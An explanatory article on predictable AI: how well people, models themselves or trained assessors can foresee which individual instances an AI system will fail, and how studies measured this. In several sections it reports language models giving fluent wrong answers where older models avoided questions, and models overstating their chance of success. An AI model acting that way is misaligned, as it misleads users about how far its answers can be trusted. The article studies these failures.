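# Should predictable per-instance AI performance take priority over higher average capability?

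## What does it mean for an AI system's performance to be predictable?

Predictable AI is a field of research on how well people, or other programs, can anticipate where an AI system will succeed or fail. It looks at single cases, or instances, such as one question to a chatbot or one journey in a self-driving car. Researchers usually evaluate AI more coarsely, by running a system on a large set of test questions and ranking it against other systems by the share it gets right. Two systems with the same share can still differ a great deal in how easy it is to predict which questions they will get right.

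*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper that set out the field's programme, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each succeeds on an average of 62.5% of journeys, which vary in how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows only the route can predict fairly well whether the car will cope. Car B's failures depend on fog in the same way. For C and D, the forecaster can still predict well but needs to know both the road and the weather. No simple rule about road and fog fits the failures of E and F, and there may be no pattern to find. A passenger in car A can therefore look at the map and decide to drive the mountain stretch by hand, while a passenger in car F knows only the 62.5% average.

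Fifteen researchers wrote the paper, most of them at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the University of Cambridge. The first author is Lexin Zhou, and the last is José Hernández-Orallo, who holds posts at both universities and has long studied how to measure machine intelligence. Zhou, Casares and colleagues revised the paper, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the new version, *Predictable artificial intelligence*, in January 2026. Both versions claim that a more predictable system is preferable, all else being equal. They also make the stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance. The six-car example supports only the first claim, because it gives all the cars the same average.

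### What an average leaves out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with many instances of each. The system gets a score on every instance, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and researchers then summarize the scores in one or two numbers, such as percentage accuracy. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) objected to this summarizing in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. In one of their examples, a program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The 90% also depended on which faces were in the test. The same program would have scored higher on light-skinned faces alone.

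Averaging over different tasks also raises the problem of how to weight them. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, weights a task on understanding sports the same as one on causal reasoning in its overall score, and few people who quote that score have thought about whether the two should count equally.

Burnell and colleagues wanted researchers to break results down by the features that might matter, annotate test instances with those features, and publish every system's score on every instance, so that anyone could look for patterns in the failures. They cited an earlier analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still finds a disproportionate focus on aggregate scores, and offers an archive of more than 10.7 million individual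 responses to show that releasing item-level data is feasible.

### The definition

In the paper, validity means how good the outcome on an instance is, by whatever measure matters, such as correctness, safety, or a passenger's safe arrival. The full definition covers populations of systems and users that change over time. The simple case has one system and one user, with instances *i* drawn from the range of cases the system will encounter. Let *p*(*i*) be the true chance that the system succeeds on instance *i*. Expected validity is the average of *p*(*i*) over all the instances, which for right-or-wrong tasks is expected accuracy.

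For predictability one also needs a forecaster. A predictor *p̂* looks at an instance and gives a probability of success, *p̂*(*i*). Afterwards the outcome *v* arrives, 1 or 0, and a scoring rule *S* turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a penalty. The rule has to be of a kind ("strictly proper") that gives the lowest expected penalty only to a forecaster who states the true probability. Unpredictability, *Q*, is the lowest expected penalty that any predictor in a chosen family *F* can reach within a budget *b*:

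*Q* = min E[ *S*( *p̂*(*i*), *v* ) ], where the minimum runs over all predictors *p̂* in *F* that the budget *b* allows.

The budget can be computing power, data or the number of features a predictor may use. Take the family of simple logistic formulas and let *b* be the number of features. With *b* = 1, car A has low unpredictability and car C has high unpredictability. With *b* = 2, car C's unpredictability drops too, because the predictor has improved and not because the car has changed. E and F stay hard to predict. The definition needs a family of predictors because some things look unpredictable until someone finds a better method, so a claim that something is predictable must specify by whom and with what. The family may consist of people, the system's own statements of confidence, or assessors, which are separate models that estimate the probability that a system will succeed on a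 given instance.

Nobody can search a whole family of predictors, so experiments measure only the penalty of the particular assessors that somebody built. The system is at least as predictable as that penalty indicates, but a bad result may be due to a poor assessor rather than an unpredictable system.

Predicting whether a system will succeed at a task is also a different problem from doing the task. Zhou and colleagues call the task the base problem and the prediction the "alt" problem. A passenger needs to foresee only whether the car will arrive safely, not each turn of the wheel, which would require foreseeing the other traffic too. In another of their examples, the system's output is trivial to predict but its success is harder to predict. A company wants to route customer complaints to one of five departments, and its program sends every complaint to department four. Predicting when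 the program is right requires working out which complaints belong in department four, which is a good part of the original routing problem.

Zhou and colleagues define predictability in this example as how often the best predictor correctly foresees success or failure. They give 0.70 for this program and 0.20 for one that picks a department at random, but both figures are too low under that definition. Department four receives 15% of the complaints, so someone who always forecast failure would be right 85% of the time for the first program, and the same forecast would be right 80% of the time for the second. Bad systems are therefore easier to predict than the table suggests, a problem discussed further below.

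### Chance, ignorance and the Brier score

The usual penalty is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect score is zero. If a system has a 0.7 chance of success on some instance and the forecaster correctly says 0.7, the penalty is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, when the system succeeds and 0.7², or 0.49, when it fails. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other forecast has a lower expected score on this instance, because the remaining error is due to chance.

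Now imagine two chatbots that are each right on 70% of questions. The first behaves like a biased coin on every question. The second is always right on seven questions in ten and always wrong on the other three. A forecaster who says 0.7 every time scores 0.21 on both. On the first chatbot that is the end of the matter. On the second, a forecaster who learns to recognise the bad three questions in ten can bring the score down to 0. The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (irreducible) and the second epistemic (due to missing knowledge), and the Brier score splits exactly along that line:

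expected Brier score = average of *p*(*i*)(1 − *p*(*i*)) + average of (*p̂*(*i*) − *p*(*i*))².

The first term is chance, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the forecaster's error. In practice it is hard to know how much of a poor score comes from each. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, that uncertainty which at first looks like chance can turn out to be ignorance once somebody discovers a pattern.

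Raw Brier scores of a weak and a strong model are not directly comparable, because the score depends partly on the average success rate. A forecaster who knows only a system's average *p*, and states it every time, gets an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). For any of the six cars this is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. For a car that succeeds on 95% of journeys it is 0.0475, about a fifth as large, and lower is better. Yet the forecaster knows no more about which journeys will fail. Above 50%, then, a higher average is enough to lower this measure of unpredictability. The lower score does reflect that a passenger in the 95% car faces less uncertainty about the trip, but it is not evidence that anyone can pick out the bad trips in advance.

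Pacchiardi and colleagues use two measures that avoid the problem. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that always predicting the average success rate scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, whatever the average is. AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing and always predicting the average both score 0.5.

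AUROC is also limited, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. A predictor that gave every success a probability of 0.02 and every failure 0.01 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but anybody who took its probabilities literally would never use the AI system. The predictor lacks calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it were calibrated, about 80% of the cases it rated 80% would succeed. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a forecaster who always predicts the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate successes from failures.

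### The system that always fails

A system that never succeeds has an expected validity of 0 and an unpredictability of 0, because a predictor that predicts failure every time is always right. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) is symmetrical, so a system that is right 5% of the time gets the same 0.0475 as one that is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the aim has to be some balance of low unpredictability and high expected validity. Pacchiardi and colleagues met the same problem when they designed their benchmark. If they had ranked pairs by the quality of the predictions alone, a language model that always fails would have ranked first.

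One way to define predictability is by how a user can act on forecasts of failure. If an assessor predicts that the system will fail on an instance, the user can reject that instance and pass it to a person or another system. The assessor's threshold for acceptance is set as low as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted instances below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The share of instances accepted at that threshold is the predictably valid region.

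The cars illustrate the measure, with slightly idealised numbers. Suppose car A fails on all roads beyond a certain windingness and only on those. An assessor that uses the map can accept 62.5% of journeys without error, so the region is at least that large at any error limit. If car F's failures have no pattern, 37.5% of any batch of accepted journeys will go wrong, and the region is empty at a 10% limit. Now add a seventh car that succeeds on 95% of journeys and fails without pattern. At the 10% limit, its region covers every journey and is much larger than car A's. At a 1% limit, its region is empty and car A's is larger. The system that always fails has an empty region at every limit. The measure therefore rewards both accuracy and the ability to foresee failures, and the balance between them depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

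*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a related notion, the validity envelope, as the largest part of the range of instances on which expected validity is at least a given level and the forecasting penalty is at most another. The envelope's definition also limits how poor the forecasts inside it can be, while the predictably valid region counts only the system's errors.

### Consistency, robustness and explanation

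Engineers treat predictability as one of several parts of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to separate it from consistency, robustness and safety, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts these categories and adds two more. Both works use "predictability" more narrowly than Zhou and colleagues do, to mean how well a system's own confidence predicts its success. An outside assessor might still be able to predict a system's performance quite well even if the system's own confidence is uninformative.

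Consistency concerns repeated runs of the same task. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer to a tax question twenty times in a row is perfectly consistent, but that doesn't help a user who cannot tell that question from the ones it answers correctly. Consistency is still mathematically related to predictability. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task with success rate *p* as (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). The chance term of the Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), so the consistency score rises as that term falls. Making a system more consistent therefore reduces the forecast error due to chance, but not the error due to the forecaster's ignorance.

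A robust system maintains its performance when conditions change. A customer-service agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" is not robust. But if it always fails on the second wording, its operator can foresee the failure and send those requests to a person. Similarly, Car A cannot handle winding roads but is still useful to someone who knows that.

Explanation usually comes after the event. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may be able to work out exactly what went wrong, even though the customer may have had no way of knowing beforehand that this delivery would fail. People can also forecast performance without being able to explain it. The passenger in car B has to check the fog but doesn't need to know how the driving software works.

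## Have more capable models become easier or harder to predict?

More capable models make fewer mistakes, so a user who trusts every answer will be wrong less often, but that doesn't mean the user can tell which answers are wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, concluded that between 2020 and 2023 this had become harder in important ways. The paper shares its first and last authors with the Predictable AI programme.

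Addition shows how models can become harder to predict as they become more capable. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. A few generations later, models could add 50-digit numbers, and people started to rely on them. A user might then find that the model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =".

### How the *Nature* study worked

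The study covered 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. They ranged from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the GPT-4 of June 2023. Developers had improved these models by scaling them up with more parameters, data and computing power, and by "shaping" many of them with further training to follow instructions and please human raters. Nine of the models came in both a raw and a shaped version, which helped to separate the effects of scaling and shaping.

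Every model attempted five sets of tasks.

| Task set | What the model had to do | Instances | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the starting city |
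| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat a text | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing |

The researchers phrased each question in 15 ways that a person might naturally use and collected about 4.2 million answers. They ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words, so the study measures how answers vary with phrasing but provides little evidence about how they vary when a user repeats the same question.

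In a first human study, participants estimated how hard the questions were. The researchers used these estimates to put all five question sets on one scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that did not answer the question.

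### Easy questions did not become safe

All the models did worse on questions that were harder for humans, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. A user with no technical knowledge could therefore form a rough expectation of a model's success from how hard a question looked.

But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level, with science scores adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

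Zhou and colleagues call this pattern difficulty discordance, meaning that a system fails on instances people find easy but succeeds on ones they find hard. Concordance, their measure of the opposite, is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, much as car A copes with every road up to a certain windingness. A high correlation between difficulty and failure does not guarantee high concordance. Suppose a model's success rate fell steadily from 80% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest. Difficulty would perfectly rank the groups of questions by success rate, but the model would still get one in five of the easiest questions wrong. The shaped models were less concordant than the raw ones, even though they were right more often.

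### Wrong answers replaced avoidance

Shaped models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones, and GPT-4 hardly avoided any. Shaped models correctly answered some of the questions that raw models avoided, but gave plausible wrong answers to many others. Among the questions a model did not get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of avoiding also grew with the computing power used in training.

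A cautious system would avoid answering more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, so a user could not treat an answer to a hard question as a sign that the model could answer it correctly.

Stability across phrasings, meaning the chance that an answer stays in the same category, such as correct, when the phrasing changes, did improve. Shaped models were more stable, especially in the GPT family, though they remained sensitive to phrasing on some questions at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

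In a second human study, participants saw the models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. This tests whether people can check an answer, not whether they can predict a failure. The dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer as correct. Participants rarely did this on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple, but the rate was low enough to be safe in very few other areas. They could recognise that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it.

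### Did the models become "less reliable"?

The title holds only for a particular meaning of reliability. Zhou and colleagues count both correct and avoidant answers as "prudent", so a model becomes less prudent whenever it gives more wrong answers, even if it also gives many more correct ones. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 60, while a newer one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. Prudence drops from 80% to 65%, but the share of attempted answers that are wrong also drops, from 50% to 37%. A user of the newer model receives more wrong answers in total but has more reason to believe any given answer.

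Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, so it is a stretch to call it caution. Still, users who got such text could tell that the model had failed, which they can't tell from a fluent wrong answer alone.

The models were bound to become somewhat less predictable once they stopped failing at every sum. This cannot explain the discordance, because a model that gets half the sums right could still get all the easy ones right. The best-supported finding is therefore narrower than the paper's title. In most of the tasks, no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to safely stop checking the answers.

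### Criticism and newer examples

Four outside academics commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Their main complaint was the age of the models. The journal received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, an early "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o but not necessarily to o1, and reported that o1-preview did much better on the paper's example questions in manual tests. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that the study tested anagrams, long additions and city distances, which are unusually hard for language models and which few people use them for. Josep Curto noted that the human participants were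 not experts, a limitation Zhou and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper, along with the absence of reasoning models and of models that use outside tools.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the gap with a document of examples, which they describe as anecdotal, from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has the wrong letters, when the answer was "yummy". On several of the hardest tasks, the two o1 models worked for about a minute or more and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The examples show that discordance still existed in late-2024 models, but not how common it was. Haya Coll's trial of o1-preview is also an anecdote. Both accounts could easily be right if the newer models failed less often but still sometimes failed on easy questions.

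### Easy questions in late 2026

Current models do far better on easy questions, though still not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on November 24, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a "seed" prompt and three close variants that have, for example, different objects or a different layout.

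*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The exam's main measure, "family pass^4", is stricter, because a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

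The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each of the 16 answers in a family had a separate 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 0.97^16, or 61%, of families. If a model instead always got a given prompt right or always got it wrong, and the four prompts in a family were independent of each other, it would pass 0.97^4, or 88.5%. The observed 85.8% is much closer to 88.5%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of families.

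The same numbers give a rough estimate of how concentrated the errors are. At 97% accuracy, a model makes 0.48 errors per sixteen answers on average. Only 14.2% of families contain any errors, so a family with at least one error has about 3.4 wrong answers out of sixteen. If errors were independent, it would have about 1.2. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single attempts right, the figure is about 4.6. Even so, the top five models solved every family at least once.

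Concentrated errors may follow a pattern that a forecaster could learn. The score that Kelly and colleagues use does not test this, because a model gets zero for a family whether it always fails or gets only one answer in sixteen wrong.

Part of the pattern is already visible in the wrong answers, 73% of which were errors of visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that mistakes about position, direction or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. It also reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Even if all the other errors fell on text-only prompts, the models would fail on prompts with images about twice as often as on those without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

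How hard a question looks to a person doesn't help much in predicting failures here, because people find all of the questions easy. At least three of four human raters had answered each seed prompt correctly, and Faisal reports that raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher than that but still fail some questions that most raters get right. This is a milder form of the discordance that Zhou and colleagues found. The tests are too different to compare directly, but 97% on single attempts is far above LLaMA's scores of under 60% on the easiest questions.

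The exam is also harder than a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd to a human reader. The five models were available in May and June 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores are useful for comparing models on known weak spots, but they probably overstate how often the same models fail on everyday easy questions.

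### Are the remaining errors becoming more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how much of a model's error repeats from one attempt to the next and how much is random. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if nearly all the error is scatter.

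Suppose a model passes a coding task with a single pass-or-fail test on a share *p* of its attempts. Its mean squared error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. Over many such tasks, error-incoherence is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the overall error rate. The numerator is the chance term of the Brier score. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while this term falls, as long as the error rate falls proportionally faster.

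Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still much more random in the longer attempts, though accuracy was almost the same.

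Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but the effect of size on how repeatable their errors were depended on the question. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more repeatable than smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, errors became more random with size or stayed about as random, and the researchers describe the trend toward more randomness as noisy.

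The paper concludes more broadly that advanced AI is more likely to fail through accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM criticizes this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that a model with a tiny error can score as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The single-test example supports the first point, since a model that passes 99% of the time has an incoherence score of 0.99. Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right.

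In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. They also tested models on 175 short questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain contradictory answers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so it may miss subtler ones.

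For a forecaster, the total amount of randomness matters more than its share of the error. In the results from both Qwen3 and Humanity's First Exam, better models make fewer errors on easy questions, and a good part of the remaining error is concentrated or repeatable enough that someone might learn to predict it. Chance plays a larger role on hard questions with long reasoning. Averaging several attempts can reduce this randomness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually cannot average its attempts, because it gets only one.

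## Can a failure be predicted before the system runs?

People can try to predict where an AI system will fail by guessing from experience, asking the system itself, or using an assessor trained on its past results. All three methods can beat chance. Trained assessors are the most thoroughly tested, but their forecasts get worse on unfamiliar tasks, and so far they can reach very low error rates only by rejecting almost everything.

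### People

People can tell roughly which questions a model is likely to fail, as the 2024 *Nature* study found, but predicting single answers is much harder. In the online quiz *A GPT-4 capability forecasting challenge* (2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited the public to predict which problems GPT-4 would solve. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that people did only marginally better than random guessing. The quiz may understate how well people would do on ordinary requests, since a quiz writer has reason to choose problems with surprising results.

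Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied a likely cause in *Do large language models perform the way people expect?* (2024). People generalise from the answers they have already seen. If a colleague solves a hard physics problem, we can reasonably expect them to manage school algebra, but the same inference is much weaker for a language model. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues' summary of the results, people who had interacted with a model overestimated how well it would do afterwards, especially when the model was large and the stakes were high.

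Even careful testing in one subject may not show how a model will do on the next question in that subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict one column of a data table from the others, using data such as social surveys and medical records. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and 81% was between columns of the same dataset. Some columns are hard for any method to predict. Adjusting for this raised the share between datasets to 53%, so models do have stronger and weaker subjects. But a user cares about the unadjusted performance, and a few successful checks on a survey are weak evidence of how well the model will predict the next column.

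### The system itself

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success. All the models were overconfident, though most could distinguish successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, so their poor choices came from errors in those estimates.

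*Blind Spots* (2026) measured the overconfidence of newer models on terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description before starting. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. These averages don't show whether a model gives lower estimates for the tasks it will fail.

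Asking models about effort or ability may predict failure better than asking about confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, the effort involved, their ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure best. The best rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This gain is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose each model's best rating after seeing the results.

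The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate experiment on hard questions, the models reflected first and could then decline to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of its attempted questions right after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after reflecting on effort, and 41.5% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. Even then, almost six in ten of its attempted answers were wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. Its ratings before answering contained useful information, but it rarely declined.

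Ren and colleagues found that a model's rating of its own skill at a whole task was comparatively unreliable. Its predictions on individual cases were more informative, since those closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate. But the AUROC for spotting errors this way ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and was highest on tasks where the model did well, so users get the least warning on the tasks where the model is weakest. This method also requires running the model first.

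### How to train an assessor

An assessor learns from a record of what the system got right and wrong:

1. Run the system on many instances with known answers and mark each result 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. Describe each instance in numbers, using only what is available before the system runs. A common choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have similar numbers.
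3. Train a classifier to turn those numbers into a probability of success.
4. Test the classifier on instances that it did not see in training, and choose a probability below which to reject.

Hernández-Orallo's group made an early attempt to predict GPT-3's failures at data wrangling, which means tidying up messy data such as dates in different formats. They rejected every case that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, but the other 54% of failures got through.

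An assessor of this kind does not use the system's answer, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect its prediction, and the main system spends no computing time on rejected cases. But every new model needs its own record of successes and failures. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried to reduce this work by training one assessor on many models' results, so that a new model needs only a short test.

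### What PredictaBoard found

For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For each model, they trained 12 assessors to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs performed close to guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7.

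An accuracy-rejection curve shows how useful such forecasts are by plotting the system's accuracy on accepted questions against the share of questions rejected. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. Rejecting 20 at random leaves its expected accuracy at 75%. If an assessor instead rejects 20 that include ten the model would have got wrong, the model gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or about 81%. The curve rises faster when the assessor is better at predicting failures.

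The most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the exam right. At a 20% error limit, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. This share, called the predictably valid region, shrank drastically at 10% and 5%, and at stricter limits it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the same assessors, without retraining them, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions of other kinds. The regions were even smaller, and the probabilities were less well calibrated.

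The researchers also looked at the assessor's worst forecasts for GPT-4o. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those the assessor had given the highest chance of success were short, and many looked straightforward. Of the questions it got right, those given the lowest chance were very long and often about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these surprises to the model and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. But an assessor that had only learned to treat long questions as hard would make the same errors, and one with a better description of the questions might avoid some of them.

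### Scoring what a question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. They wrote 18 scoring rubrics with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth score records how hard the answer is to guess.

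The levels are supposed to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated this against human results, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally-Anne test, a child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and went out, and that Anne then hid it somewhere else. The child has to realise that Sally, who knows nothing of this, will still check the basket first. They suggest that this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it.

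GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers call the result ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Five of them scored a sample of 900 questions by hand and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their scores and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good, though people outside the team might read the rubrics differently. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o as the annotator, but using a much smaller LLaMA model made the later forecasts moderately worse.

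Fifteen models then answered the questions, and the researchers used the results to measure each model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, for instance, they took only the questions whose natural-science demand was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would cut that model's average accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

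The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives a simplified example with four scales. A system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Its abilities exceed the demands on every scale except the second, where it has 2 and needs 4. That shortfall predicts failure, however strong the system is on the other scales, and also explains it. Raising the second ability to 4 would bring the chance of success only to about even, because an ability is defined as the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time.

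### Forecasts on familiar and new tasks

The main assessor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns from one model's results which combinations of the 19 scores go with success, and it does not use the ability profiles. Once the questions have scores, training takes about four seconds per model on a laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a random forest that uses word embeddings and with a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

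They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better), then average calibration error (lower is better).

| Test questions | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
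| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The demand scores separate successes from failures better than the fine-tuned model does on new material. On familiar tasks they do no better, though their probabilities are more accurate. The word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because the wording that went with success in the old benchmarks doesn't go with it in the new ones.

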